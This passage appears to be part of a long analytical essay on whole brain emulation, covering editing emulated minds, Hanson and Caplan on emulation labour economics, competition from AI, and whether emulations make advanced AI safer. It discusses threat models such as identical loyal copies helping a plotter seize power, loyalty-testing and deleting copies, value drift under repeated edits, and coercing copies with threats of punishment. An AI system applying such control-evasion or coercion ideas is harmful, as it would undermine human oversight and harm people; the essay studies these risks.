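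Long scenes cause a worse problem, because small disturbances in a brain may grow. If a disturbance doubled every tenth of a second, it would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, times larger after ten seconds, and the gradient would be useless. Gradients might therefore help edit a flinch at the sight of a dog, but not loyalty over a year.

The cost might be reasonable if the scenes are short. Six thousand ten-second scenes last 16.7 hours in total, which an emulation running at five times real time would finish in 3.3 hours. If computing the gradients takes four times as long as running the scenes, one pass would cost about $530,000 at $40,000 an hour, plus storage. By comparison, the blind search, with 1,000 copies each living through one day, would cost $192 million.

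### How far the comparison applies to brains

Most of the editing experiments used models with 1 to 8 billion weights. A human brain has over 10,000 times as many synapses as these models have weights, and an emulation would also have plasticity rules that its makers might have got slightly wrong. Gradient-based editing could exploit those errors just as a blind search could.

Language models usually stay fixed after an edit, whereas a brain keeps learning. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) warns that a map of a model's components becomes unreliable as training continues. It reports that, on an arithmetic task, predicting where the components would be later worked better than relying on a fixed map. An emulation would also keep learning, so it would need new maps throughout its life, and that learning might strengthen an edit, weaken it or spread it to other behaviour.

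Facts are also easier to edit than most of what people might want to change. *CounterMoral* (2026) applies ROME to moral judgements by treating an action as the subject and the verdict on it as the fact. Even if this works perfectly, changing someone's verdict on one lie would fall far short of making them honest.

In some ways a brain may be easier to edit than a language model. People can learn from a single dog bite without forgetting their address, so an editor could use the brain's own learning to make some changes, as Ramirez's team did in mice. Brain activity is also sparse in places. If 5% of cells respond to each memory, two unrelated memories share about 5% of their active cells, and an edit like ROME's to one would make only about a twentieth of the same change to the other, compared with half if 50% of cells responded. Related memories overlap more, so editing the memory of the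 dog would still affect the memory of the street.

An emulation could also tell the editor what an edit felt like. It might say that dogs no longer frighten it but that its sister's face seems unfamiliar, a side effect that no list of test questions would have included. Language models can describe themselves too, but nobody knows how far to trust those descriptions. People describe themselves more reliably, but they can still be wrong. After some strokes, patients who can't move an arm insist that they can. An emulation whose loyalties had changed might sincerely report that nothing was different, so the editor would do better to have an unedited copy of the same person question it.

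## Emulations as workers: wages, growth and selection

An employer might want to edit an emulation's loyalties or its need for sleep. How much it would pay for such edits depends on what emulations are worth as workers and on how much it could gain simply by choosing whom to copy.

### Copying a contract lawyer

Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, considers a world in which engineers can copy brains but cannot yet build human-level AI. His example is an emulated contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy, which would start from scratch while the original keeps her job and her spouse. From there, wages fall in four steps:

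1. She agrees if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which requires wages that cover some minimum standard of living.
2. The copy needs no savings. If wages are high enough, it can borrow the price of its own hardware and repay the loan from its earnings.
3. The same reasoning applies to the next copy, so she keeps agreeing until lawyers' wages have fallen to her minimum.
4. Many other contract lawyers won't work for that little and leave the trade, even though it now has more lawyers than before.

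Even a few such people are enough to lower wages, unless there are so few that they can conspire to keep wages up. Emulations can also enter trades that none of them has learned, because a copy can borrow to pay for training. Hanson expected janitors to keep their jobs longer than programmers, since early emulations would lack good bodies.

An emulation's lowest possible wage is the cost of running it, which is mostly hardware rent. Hanson doesn't expect emulations to become as poor as possible, because the copies that earn the best return on investment spread fastest in the long run, and some leisure may pay for itself. He expects competition to eliminate only the "frills" that don't.

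### The break-even with a human worker

At the 2026 estimates of $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, an emulation running at five times real time costs $4,000 to $16,000 per subjective hour. To match a worker who costs $50 an hour, the price has to fall 80- to 320-fold. The number of halvings this takes is

$$\log_2 80 \approx 6.3 \quad\text{to}\quad \log_2 320 \approx 8.3$$

The table also shows a $200-an-hour expert, and assumes that prices halve every two years.

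| Running cost per hour | Cost per subjective hour | Halvings to reach $50 | Years | Halvings to reach $200 | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20,000 | $4,000 | 6.3 | 13 | 4.3 | 9 |
| $40,000 | $8,000 | 7.3 | 15 | 5.3 | 11 |
| $80,000 | $16,000 | 8.3 | 17 | 6.3 | 13 |

These figures assume that the emulation works every hour it runs. If it sleeps for eight hours a day and relaxes for four, it works only half the time, which doubles the cost per hour of work and adds one halving.

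On this schedule, emulations would match the cost of the $50 worker between about 2039 and 2043, before Schons expects the first human emulation to exist. By 2048 the middle estimate would fall to about $4 per subjective hour. Emulations could then undercut most office workers in rich countries from the first day, as long as enough copies shared the cost of the scan. A $20 billion scan shared among a million copies adds $20,000 to the price of each. If prices levelled off in 2040, a subjective hour would cost about $62, and Hanson's process would start only in better-paid trades.

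### An economy that doubles every month

Investors today can build machines quickly, but they can't build workers. In a standard textbook model, output $Y$ depends on machines $K$ and workers $L$:

$$Y = A\,K^{0.3}L^{0.7}$$

Here $A$ stands for the level of technology. Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, while doubling the machines alone raises it by only 23%, because there are no extra workers to run the new ones. If factories can make workers, in the form of computers that run emulations, growth depends mainly on how quickly factories can make more factories.

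In *The Age of Em*, Hanson estimates this speed from today's manufacturing. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2016), by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander, quotes Hanson's claim that machine shops and factories take one to three months to make machines equivalent to their own. In Bet On It's *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, quotes another example, a special 3D printer that can print about half of its own parts in three days. If the other parts took equally long, the printer could copy itself in about a week. If they took ten times as long, it could do so in about five weeks.

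Hanson also extrapolates from history. According to *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, growth became more than fifty times faster when farming replaced foraging, and again when industry replaced farming. The economy now doubles about every 15 years, so another fiftyfold jump would shorten that to 3.6 months. In the book, he uses this method to estimate a doubling time of one week to one month, which requires a jump of 180- to 780-fold. He settles on one month, which would multiply output by 4,096 in a year. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes a later, more cautious forecast by Hanson, in which the economy doubles "every few months or faster" after a transition of about a decade.

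Caplan calls the monthly doubling the book's "single craziest claim". He expects hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning laws, scarce natural resources, and any crucial task that emulations do badly and people must do slowly. He says he would be amazed if emulations even doubled the growth rate. Hanson answers in *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that a sceptic could have said the same before farming or industry. He accepts that regulation would delay the start but thinks some city or nation would eventually remove the obstacles, because doing so might let it dominate the world.

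Hanson is right that economies have overcome bottlenecks before, but two earlier jumps are very little to extrapolate from. The printer also needs refined materials and computer chips, and a chip factory takes years to build. Energy would also soon become a limit. People use about 20 terawatts, and about 170,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use doubled every month along with output, it would pass that total in just over 13 months. More efficient machines would postpone the limit, but each halving of the energy needed per unit of output would add only one month.

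Matching a human worker's wage would not be enough to produce this growth, either. An H100 costs very roughly $25,000 and rents for $2 an hour, so it takes about 17 months to earn back its price, not counting electricity. For the economy to double monthly, investments would have to pay for themselves in about six weeks, even if their owners reinvested everything. The hardware would have to be about 12 times cheaper relative to what the emulation earns, so its relative price would have to halve another three or four times.

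### People who live on wages and people who own capital

A person competing with emulations can charge only about as much per hour as an emulation's subjective hour costs. Once that cost is below what a person needs to live on, wages alone can no longer support anyone whose work emulations can do.

Owners of shares, land and patents get much richer because total output keeps rising. If investments grow as fast as an economy that doubles every month, $10,000 becomes about $41 million in a year, but people with no savings get none of these investment gains.

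Hanson therefore advises people to diversify before the transition, and suggests markets where they could trade part of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. They would have to trade early, because nobody would pay much for future wages once emulations looked likely. He also prefers taxing emulations to banning them, and would give the proceeds to people who would otherwise lose. He notes that, if each copy is counted separately, this would tax the poor to benefit the relatively rich. He concedes that governments often fail to make bargains that would leave everyone better off.

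Caplan doubts that human owners would keep their property for long. Assuming a 0.5% chance that each generation of emulations seizes it, he calculates a chance of about 40% per calendar year. In a later post on Econlib (2016), he says humans would probably be wiped out within about a year. Hanson replies that he offered only a reasonable hope, not a guarantee.

The 40% chance assumes about 100 generations in a year, so it depends heavily on how fast emulations run. At 1,000 times human speed, a year would contain about 40 generations of 25 years, which lowers the chance to 18%. At five times human speed, the limit in the 2026 estimates, it would contain a fifth of a generation, and the chance falls to 0.1%. Speed also determines how long Hanson's era lasts. He expects it to take a year or two because fast emulations would live through millennia in that time, but at five times human speed,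 living through one millennium would take 200 years.

### Choosing whom to copy

Even if emulations are as hard to edit as Hanson believes, an employer can choose carefully whom to copy. In a Slate Star Codex example, Google fills a thousand programming jobs with copies of one very able and hard-working person. If ability follows a bell curve, the best of a million people is typically about 4.9 standard deviations above average. An employer can get this advantage from employment records and interviews, without knowing anything about how the person's brain works.

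Copies of the best worker would not fill every job. Hanson expects large families of copies to do worse in creative work, because they think alike, and better in fields such as contract law, where clients value a standard product with a known reputation.

An employer could restore an emulation from a rested snapshot instead of editing out its fatigue. In Shulman's version, the employer saves an emulation at its most productive, starts a fresh copy from that snapshot for each short task, and deletes the copy afterwards. He thinks this could multiply productivity severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. In an example from Slate Star Codex, an emulation goes on holiday every day. Each morning its employer makes a thousand copies to do the work, and they all remember a life of constant holidays.

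Slate Star Codex describes an emulated worker with $10 in savings in a world where a year of computing costs $100. By slowing down to a thousandth of normal speed, the worker could retire and live indefinitely on 1% interest. But a slow emulation still needs its memory stored. At the 2026 estimates, running at a thousandth of human speed costs about $70,000 a year, while storing one snapshot costs about $840,000, so slowing down further would save little.

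### Docile workers

Caplan thinks employers would select for temperament as well as ability. He expects them to copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little private life, and treat them as slaves, because owners of docile slaves don't have to spend resources frightening them into obedience (*Robin's Turing Test*, Bet On It).

He also argues that copying removes a practical obstacle to slavery. An owner normally doesn't know how much a slave could produce, so the slave can hide some of their ability. In another post on Econlib (2016), he proposes making a few dozen copies and giving them life-or-death reasons to excel. The owner then knows what every other copy can do and can threaten to punish any that does less.

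Hanson mainly replies that pain motivates people mostly in routine physical work. According to Overcoming Bias, the best comparison for emulations is the few hundred most productive people alive today, and nobody gets good work out of such people by torturing them. Caplan counters that Stalin's nuclear scientists built a bomb while fearing execution, though he concedes that Soviet and Nazi slaves were normally unproductive. Overcoming Bias' *The Future of Slavery* treats control over a worker's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, so an emulation's creditors might own much of its income without controlling its pain.

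Hanson also points out that the first scans would destroy the brain, so the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment or die against their will. This argument is good for the first generation but weaker for later ones, since a copy can end up with an owner the original never met.

The dispute matters a great deal to Hanson's forecast. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Caplan says that everything depends on who gets copied, and that no standard theory predicts who that will be. Hanson then challenged him to check five random pages of the book, and Caplan judged 80% of the claims wrong. Hanson counted 63% as wrong from the same details, and attributed half of those to Caplan's assumption that emulations would be literally robot-like.

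Caplan's prediction is much more plausible if owners can easily edit emulations. Suppose an owner wants ability found in one person in 1,000 and docility found in one in 100, and the two traits are unrelated. One person in 100,000 has both, which is about 80,000 people worldwide. If only 10,000 people volunteer for a scan that destroys their brains, the expected number with both traits is 0.1, so the first owners would probably have to choose between ability and docility. An owner who could edit emulations to be docile would copy the most able volunteer and then make that edit.

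### Editing motivation

Alexander expects employers to do that sort of editing, for example by raising the dose of a virtual stimulant if an emulated lawyer started thinking about philosophy at work. Stimulants such as Adderall already help people concentrate, and most of the reasons not to take them constantly are side effects, which a virtual drug could largely avoid.

He is more worried about employers controlling workers' sense of reward. An employer who could switch a worker's feelings of pleasure on and off could make the worker want nothing except the task, which he considers worse than slavery. He also thinks moral objections would not prevent this, because employers could copy the 1% of people who don't object.

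Changing an emulation's alertness, pleasure or sexual desire requires relatively little knowledge of what to target in the brain. Hanson predicts that emulations may suppress sexual desire to save time. The difficulty of understanding the brain therefore gives workers only partial protection from editing, because particular memories and values are much harder to find than the controls for alertness or pleasure.

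In *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson answers that single-minded workers would be less productive. He argues that breaks improve people's work however motivated they are, that a wandering mind notices problems and opportunities a focused one misses, and that workers who ignore their colleagues tend to lose out to those who don't. He adds that Alexander, who wrote long essays in his spare time while working full-time in medicine, is the sort of person an employer would copy unedited.

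That reply is convincing for a manager or a scientist, but less so for a copy that exists for 50 minutes to check one contract. Such a copy doesn't need a break, won't meet its colleagues again, and has little use for an idea about next year. Employers might therefore leave long-lived workers mostly alone and drug the short-lived ones. If most copies were short-lived, as *The Age of Em* predicts, Alexander would be right about most of the workforce.

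Hanson foresaw a version of this in 1994. He wrote that values could change even faster if someone combined drugs or torture with experiments rerun from identical starting points, and that someone would probably do it if it worked. He didn't advocate it, and suspected that ordinary human variety would supply enough willing workers. Lenders would speed up the process without altering anyone's brain, because they would prefer to finance people content with long hours and low pay.

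### Groups of copies with shared goals

Shulman argues that competition would favour superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. Because a self-interested copy would try to escape, deleting a worker after every task is efficient only if the worker accepts deletion, as a member of a superorganism would.

The group could also trust its members if it exhaustively tested one snapshot's loyalties, using staged situations and direct observation of the software, and then used copies of that snapshot for all its work. Each copy would work for a short time and agree to be deleted before its experiences could change its values. The group would need a good test for loyalty but would not have to edit it.

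When wages barely cover the cost of hardware, a small advantage in earnings could determine which emulations keep running. Suppose an ordinary emulation earns $100 a day and its hardware costs $100 a day. If members of a superorganism earn $105, they can offer $103 for the same hardware, and the ordinary emulation can no longer afford to run.

Shulman expects superorganisms to profit from better emulations too. A developer who spends millions improving a worker has to earn the money back. If the improved worker copies itself without limit, its wages fall to subsistence and the developer earns little. A superorganism would limit its own numbers and keep the profit, without needing a court to enforce a patent.

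In *Shulman On Superorgs* (Overcoming Bias), Hanson accepts that copies with the same training would coordinate a bit better, but he thinks contracts and property rights provide most of the same benefits. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from other families of copies.

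Hanson's strongest objection is about learning. If a superorganism keeps returning to one snapshot, its members forget whatever they learned at work. If it lets them specialise instead, their values may drift apart, and there may be no easy way to merge a thousand specialists back into one mind. The emulation with the best average performance across all the tasks may be worse at each task than a specialist.

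The case for superorganisms also depends on editing. If editors could transfer what one copy had learned, such as a year of French, to another copy, a superorganism could combine its members' skills while keeping their values fixed. If these edits interfere with each other, Hanson is probably right that loyal groups would stay fairly small.

### Competition from AI

All of this assumes that emulations arrive before comparable AI. Hanson expected that order partly because AI researchers told him informally that their fields had made 5 to 10% of the necessary progress in 20 years. At that pace, human-level AI would take 200 to 400 years. Slate Star Codex objected in 2016 that he had ignored larger surveys of AI researchers, and that engineers rarely succeed by copying biology. Cars don't imitate muscles, for example, and the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't flap its wings. AI has since advanced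 much faster than Hanson's informal survey suggested.

According to the forum memo that the 2026 running costs come from, AI would do nearly all the same work for far less money. A language model uses about 3,000 tokens (pieces of words) to write a 2,000-word report. At the $10 to $30 per million tokens that companies charged for their best models, the report costs 3 to 9 cents. If an emulation needs three subjective hours to write it, the report costs $24,000 at the middle estimate, at least 250,000 times as much. The 20,000 H100s that run one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

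The comparison is rough because the AI's report may be worse, and a model that could fully replace a good lawyer might need more hardware. By the memo's estimate, the same hardware would still run 200 future models if each needed 100 chips.

Seven or eight halvings of chip prices could bring the cost of an emulation down to a lawyer's wage, but AI would get cheaper too, so the emulation would be just as expensive relative to an AI. Only a more efficient emulation would close that gap. A neural network trained to imitate an emulation might run on about 15 H100s, for $30 an hour. That is less than the $50 worker costs, and 15 H100s is close to the 8 to 16 that the memo allows for a leading AI model. But nobody has built such a network, and it would still imitate a brain in which much of the activity has nothing to do with office work.

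AI also undermines the market for docile emulations. Caplan argues in *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* (Bet On It) that emulations would differ only modestly from other AI, because owners would choose robot-like people to copy. If so, an employer who can buy a capable AI has no reason to scan anyone. Hanson's economics would mostly still apply, but owners would copy AI systems instead of emulated workers. Wages would fall towards the cost of running the AI, and the gains would go to people who own capital.

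The remaining demand would come from buyers who want a particular person. A company might pay for its dead founder's judgement, or an audience might pay for new songs by a singer who can no longer perform. Copies of the singer would compete with one another, though, so the singer's family would have to limit their number to keep the price up. Jobs that only require a human being, such as serving on a jury, would be cheaper to fill with a biological human.

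Some people might also pay for their own emulation as a way to go on living, without expecting it to hold a job. A subjective year costs about $70 million at the middle estimate. That cost could halve 11 times by 2048, to about $34,000, which is less than many people spend in a year of retirement. These customers would have no use for edits that made them more obedient, but they might well pay to have a phobia removed.

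## Whether emulations would make advanced AI safer or more dangerous

AI will probably undercut emulations in the labour market. Some people still want emulations because they expect advanced AI to be dangerous, and they would like human minds running on the same kind of hardware to help design and supervise it. Opponents think trying to build emulations would mostly help the people building dangerous AI.

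### The case for emulations first

The main worry about advanced AI is that engineers will build a very capable system whose goals differ from the ones they intended. Researchers call preventing this the alignment problem. An emulation of a decent person would start out with that person's goals, so nobody would have to write them down or train them in.

Emulation could also let trusted people work faster and in greater numbers. David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, has proposed a way to produce human emulations before 2040, given unlimited funding. In the 2023 discussion *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, the organiser presents emulating alignment researchers and running them faster as a third option, besides slowing AI down and making researchers more productive. At the 2026 estimates, 100 emulated researchers would need two million H100s, about 5% of the world's stock, and would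 cost $35 billion a year. At five times real time, they would do 500 years of work in that year. Hiring 500 people for a year at $200 an hour costs about $200 million, so the emulations make sense only if particular people are irreplaceable or time is very short.

People also have long experience of judging one another. Anders Sandberg, who took part in the discussion, says we know roughly how human minds work, or at least what it looks like when something is seriously wrong with one. Colleagues would probably notice if an emulation became paranoid or overconfident. But this experience applies best to unedited emulations, because nobody has met a person who needs no sleep and can hold fifty things in mind at once.

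The argument also assumes that an emulation reproduces how the brain works inside, not just its behavior. The participants considered training a network to predict brain activity, much as a language model predicts words. Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute worried that such a network might match a brain's inputs and outputs while working differently inside, and then behave unpredictably in new situations. Dalrymple largely agreed. The same worry applies to the small network that might imitate an emulation for about $30 an hour, so the version people could afford to run in large numbers is also the one least certain to have human values.

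Some supporters hope emulations would make it harder for a hostile AI to hide, because society would have good reason to police large computers to stop criminals from enslaving stolen copies of emulated minds. However, emulations would also increase demand for chips and speed up economic growth, and either could bring advanced AI sooner.

### What copied researchers could achieve

Speed helps only if the researchers would eventually succeed. In the comments on *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, one person thought a community of ordinary alignment researchers could solve alignment in a hundred years. Another guessed that they would choose a plausible-sounding answer that didn't work, and that everyone would die at the end of the century. The second commenter still liked uploading because it should let people upgrade the researchers.

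Emulated researchers running at five times real time would take 20 years to do a subjective century of work, so AI developers would have to wait that long for their results. Making 100 copies of one excellent researcher would also have limited benefit, because the copies would share the same blind spots.

Dalrymple added in the comments that emulations made by any process he knew of would probably be unable to learn or form memories. The participants considered a gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad, scanned just before the exam. The emulation might still do well, because the medallist did most of the learning beforehand, but it couldn't spend a month mastering a new field, which research usually requires. Dalrymple thought such an emulation might be enough if people can split hard problems into short, separate pieces, though he was very unsure that they can. He didn't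 think uploading would save the world even if emulations could form memories, which is part of why he no longer pursues it.

An emulation that cannot learn has one safety advantage, which is that its values cannot drift. Its owner can restart it from the same snapshot each day and get the same person.

### Two transitions instead of one

Even a successful emulation project might only postpone the danger from AI. In chapter 14 of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers three advantages that people claim for emulation: its abilities would be easier to understand than an AI's, it would inherit human motives, and change would come more slowly. He points out that a world with emulations would probably go on to build AI anyway. It would then face two dangerous transitions, with a total risk of

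$$R_{total} = R_{em} + (1 - R_{em})\,R_{AI}$$

Here $R_{em}$ is the chance that the arrival of emulations ends in catastrophe, and $R_{AI}$ is the chance that AI does so afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk and that emulations carry a 5% risk. Emulations then reduce the total risk only if they bring the later risk from AI below 15.8%, a cut of about a fifth. Fast, well-chosen researchers might achieve that reduction if they had years to prepare, but it might not happen if an emulation economy were racing to build AI.

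In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) concluded that the risk probably depends on the order in which technologies arrive. They thought emulation would be safer if it came early, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. More tentatively, they suggested it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. They thought the risk also depended a lot on computer security, because emulations would be more likely to destabilise relations between states if computing time were easy to steal.

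Under the 2026 estimates, emulations seem unlikely to arrive gradually. Running one emulation is projected to cost roughly $20 an hour in 2048, so running a million copies of the first one would cost $20 million an hour.

### What a half-finished project would give to AI developers

A project may also stall before it produces an emulation. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* argues that solving almost the whole problem would be very good for humanity, but that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of it would be quite bad. Researchers would first produce partial brain emulations, working copies of some of what makes human brains powerful. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count. AI companies would then use these partial emulations, because they are better than emulation researchers at finding applications for them.

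The same post considers several ways around this and rejects them all.

| Way around the problem | Objection |
|---|---|
| Keep the project secret | A large team would have to avoid leaks for many years |
| Copy the brain without understanding it | A team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, which others can then train |
| Leave out the slow learning rules | The emulation might be accurate for a minute, but would be about as useful as existing language models |
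| Fill the gaps with machine learning | The result might act like a person for 30 seconds, then diverge as its artificial learning rules take over |

Whether starting an emulation project reduces the expected risk depends on how likely the project is to be finished. Suppose again that AI carries a 20% risk, that a finished emulation would lower the overall risk to 10%, and that a half-finished project would raise it to 25%. Starting the project then reduces the expected risk only if it has more than a one in three chance of being finished.

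*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates much less harm from a modest project. djbinder guesses that neuroscience accounts for about 3% of AI progress, and that $100 million would be about 7% of a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience. Multiplying the two gives 0.21% of a year, so the money would bring advanced AI forward by less than a day. djbinder counts only two major ideas in deep learning that owed a lot to neuroscience: the neural network itself (1958) and the convolutional network (1989), which is good at recognising images.

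These views conflict less than they seem to. Opponents of emulation research accept that few ideas have passed from neuroscience to AI, but think this is because neuroscience hasn't advanced very far. The historical record is good evidence about the effect of a small grant today, but not about a project close to copying a human mind. If human-level AI arrives decades before any project gets that close, the spillover will matter very little.

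*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* grants that maps of the brain's wiring may be an exception, and cites an argument by Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, that they could make AI safer. The cortex seems to learn in much the same way throughout, so scientists can already use small samples to study how it learns, and a complete map would add little that helps AI developers. Innate drives such as loneliness seem to depend on a few thousand other groups of neurons, each wired differently. Laboratories carefully study about ten of these groups a year, so covering them all would take centuries. A map could show which to study first, and knowing how compassion works in people might help engineers build something like it into an AI. Nobody has shown that this would work, but a wiring map seems less risky than research into how the cortex learns.

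The knowledge that would make emulations easy to improve is also the most likely to help AI developers. Someone who understands the cortex well enough to double an emulation's rate of learning could probably use the same method in an AI. If Hanson is right that emulations would stay opaque, a project might copy a person without revealing much about intelligence, but it would have no way to make the copy cleverer.

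### Repairs, upgrades and drift

The first emulations would probably need repairs. djbinder thinks uploading someone might well produce a person who is in effect drunk or insane, because the emulation's learning rules may be slightly wrong. Engineers who could edit the emulation might adjust it until its friends recognised it and it passed every test. But each adjustment would weaken the original reason for trusting it, because its values would partly come from engineers tuning it to behave well, which is roughly how companies already train language models.

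djbinder argues that upgrading an emulated person to be much smarter would change them far more than a drug does, and that the effects would probably be harder to interpret than those of changes to an AI whose engineers control its design. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default* is more optimistic about upgrades. It argues that an emulation might damage its own values by accident or become corrupt as it grew more powerful, but that with safeguards the process could probably go well, and that it might be worth the risk given the danger from AI.

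Small edits can add up even if each one looks harmless. Suppose a long list of yes-or-no moral questions captures someone's values, and each edit to improve the emulation's mind also flips a random 0.5% of its answers. The emulation checks itself after every edit and finds the difference too small to worry about. After $n$ edits, the share of questions on which it still agrees with the original person is

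$$A_n = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(1 + 0.99^{\,n}\right)$$

| Edits | Agreement with the previous version | Agreement with the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 10 | 99.5% | 95% |
| 50 | 99.5% | 80% |
| 100 | 99.5% | 68% |
| 200 | 99.5% | 57% |

Answering at random would give 50%. At one edit per subjective week, 200 edits take less than four subjective years, or about nine months of calendar time if the emulation runs at five times real time.

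The obvious safeguard is to compare each version with the original snapshot, not the previous version. An unedited copy could approve each edit and stop the process once the total difference reached, say, 5%, which allows only ten edits in this example. Real edits would not flip answers at random. Some might leave values alone, while others might all shift them in the same direction. An emulation that keeps choosing edits to make itself work harder could lose interest in other people much faster than in the table.

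Some changes to an emulation's values could be improvements, since people also revise their own values, sometimes for good reasons. An unedited copy asked to judge an edited one might reject an improvement or approve a disaster because it couldn't follow the reasoning of a more intelligent mind. So an emulation that is hard to edit would probably keep its human values but stay about as capable as the person it was copied from, while one that is easy to edit could become much more capable and less reliably human.

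Many available safeguards involve testing, resetting or deleting copies of an emulation. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, write that acceptable AI development has to avoid both building unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that deserve moral consideration. The danger of mistreatment is hard to dismiss when the system is an emulation of a person, and strict controls against misalignment could easily make it worse.

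### Loyal copies

An emulation with perfectly human values could still serve a human who wants to seize power. Today such a person needs many helpers, and any of them might refuse or warn someone. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 officers and each has a 1% chance of reporting it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody does is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004$$

or about one in 23,000. If the plotter uses 1,000 copies of one officer instead, and they all decide alike, the chance is 99%. The plotter can raise it further by staging the plot in a virtual world first and checking what the copies do.

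Whoever controls the emulation files could get loyal emulations without editing anyone, by copying a person who is already loyal. Editing would let them copy the most capable person instead and make that emulation loyal. But a mistake in the edit would affect every copy, so emulations serving as officers, for example, might all turn on their owner for the same reason.

The first organisation to succeed might also have a large lead. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes an exchange in which Hanson agrees with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that there is a sharp threshold in usefulness. An emulation may be nearly useless until a slight improvement lets it do a person's job, so a small technical advantage could suddenly become a big economic one.

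In 2026, running 1,000 copies of an emulation would take half the world's AI chips, so nobody could do it in secret. At the prices projected for 2048, it would cost $20,000 an hour. But someone with that much computing power could presumably use obedient AI for less money. Emulations would add most to the danger in a world that restricted AI but not emulations. Governments could reduce that danger by dividing control of each snapshot among several organisations and requiring a public record of every copy.

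### The 2026 verdict

djbinder's *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* concludes that the safety case for emulation is weak. An emulation differs from an AI in four ways that might matter: it is a specific person, it has human values, its abilities are known and limited, and people may trust it more for social or political reasons. djbinder gives little weight to the last two because engineers can design limits into an AI more easily than they can find them in a brain, and biological people with AI tools can supervise AI without emulations.

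That leaves three uses for emulations. Copies of trusted people would come too late and cost too much. An upgraded emulation would have to compete with AI systems that are already better and easier to improve. Researchers could also study an emulation as a working example of human values, but they can already interview living people, and language models have been trained on a great deal of human writing about right and wrong.

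djbinder also doubts that an emulated person would be more trustworthy than an AI, partly because researchers can see more of what happens inside a language model. This is the most debatable part of the verdict. Every variable in an emulation would be just as visible, and attempts to edit language models don't suggest that anyone understands them very well. Still, engineers have years of practice with language models and none with emulations.

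Seth Herd, commenting on the memo, agreed that emulation is unlikely to help with the risk from AI and is a bad investment. A commenter on Dalrymple's proposal objected that scanning kills the volunteer, so the few people willing to be scanned might be unusual or even fanatical, and the project would need to find good researchers among them. Others replied that astronauts also accept serious risks, and that people with only weeks to live might volunteer. Someone would therefore probably volunteer, but these replies don't show that the people most worth copying would.

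### What $100 million would buy

The memo also estimates how much good early funding would do. It assumes that emulations could matter only if the world halted further AI development after reaching human-level AI. The calculation has four steps:

1. $100 million spent before human-level AI arrives would bring emulations forward by about 0.3 months, because AI would later redo most of the work.
2. The gain matters only if the halt collapses within those 0.3 months. djbinder puts the chance at 0.3%.
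3. There is a 10% chance that emulations are useful for safety at all and, if they are, a 10% chance that world politics permits a halt. Together these make 1%.
4. If all this happens, having emulations in time lowers the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points.

Multiplying these (0.003 × 0.01 × 0.1) gives a reduction of three in a million. By the same method, $10 million would do five times as much good per dollar and $1 billion a sixth as much, so djbinder thinks a small grant might just be worthwhile.

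The second step comes from a simple model. If the halt has a constant chance $h$ of ending each month, emulations take $T$ = 12 months to build, and the money saves $\Delta$ = 0.3 months, the gain is roughly

$$V \approx h\,\Delta\,e^{-hT}$$

| Average length of the halt | Chance that it lasts 12 months | Gain from saving 0.3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 2% | 0.2% |
| 12 months | 37% | 0.9% |
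| 10 years | 90% | 0.2% |

A short halt usually ends before the emulations are ready, and a long one leaves plenty of time to finish them without the extra money, so the 0.3% is reasonable for most lengths of halt. The two 10% guesses matter more, and there is little evidence for either. Raising the chance of a halt from 10% to 50% would make the result five times as high.

The calculation also measures only the value of getting emulations slightly sooner. In a ten-year halt, emulations would probably arrive and might be very useful, even though extra funding would achieve very little.

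### Emulations during a long halt

The memo's twelve-month figure assumes that human-level AI is available to do the research. If governments stopped AI development before that point, scientists would have to do the work themselves, and by Schons's estimates a human emulation would arrive in the late 2040s at the earliest. The halt would therefore have to last more than 20 years. Early funding would be worth more in this case because no advanced AI would redo the work.

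A halt on AI that still allowed emulations would also be awkward to enforce. Governments would probably enforce a halt by restricting large groups of AI chips. The chips needed for one emulation could instead run over a thousand copies of a leading AI model, so inspectors would have to check what each large computer was running. If they couldn't, a halt strict enough to stop AI would stop emulations too.

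A long halt would remove the pressure to upgrade quickly. Suppose the researchers allowed themselves ten edits, the limit in the earlier example, and watched a copy for a subjective year after each one. If the copies ran at five times real time, this would take two years and cost about $700 million at the middle estimate. Two years would be far too long to wait for a slightly cleverer researcher during a race with AI developers, but a halt lasting decades would leave plenty of time.

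## Consent, identity and harm when a mind is edited

Careful editing means running copies of a person, changing them, and stopping the ones that turn out badly. This is ordinary software testing if emulations feel nothing, but experimentation on people if they feel what people feel.

### Whether an emulation can be harmed

Chalmers contrasts biological and functionalist theories of consciousness. Biological theorists think consciousness depends on living tissue, so no emulation could be conscious. Functionalists think it depends on how a system's parts affect one another, whatever they are made of. An emulation reproduces those effects, so if functionalists are right, a sufficiently accurate one would almost certainly be conscious.

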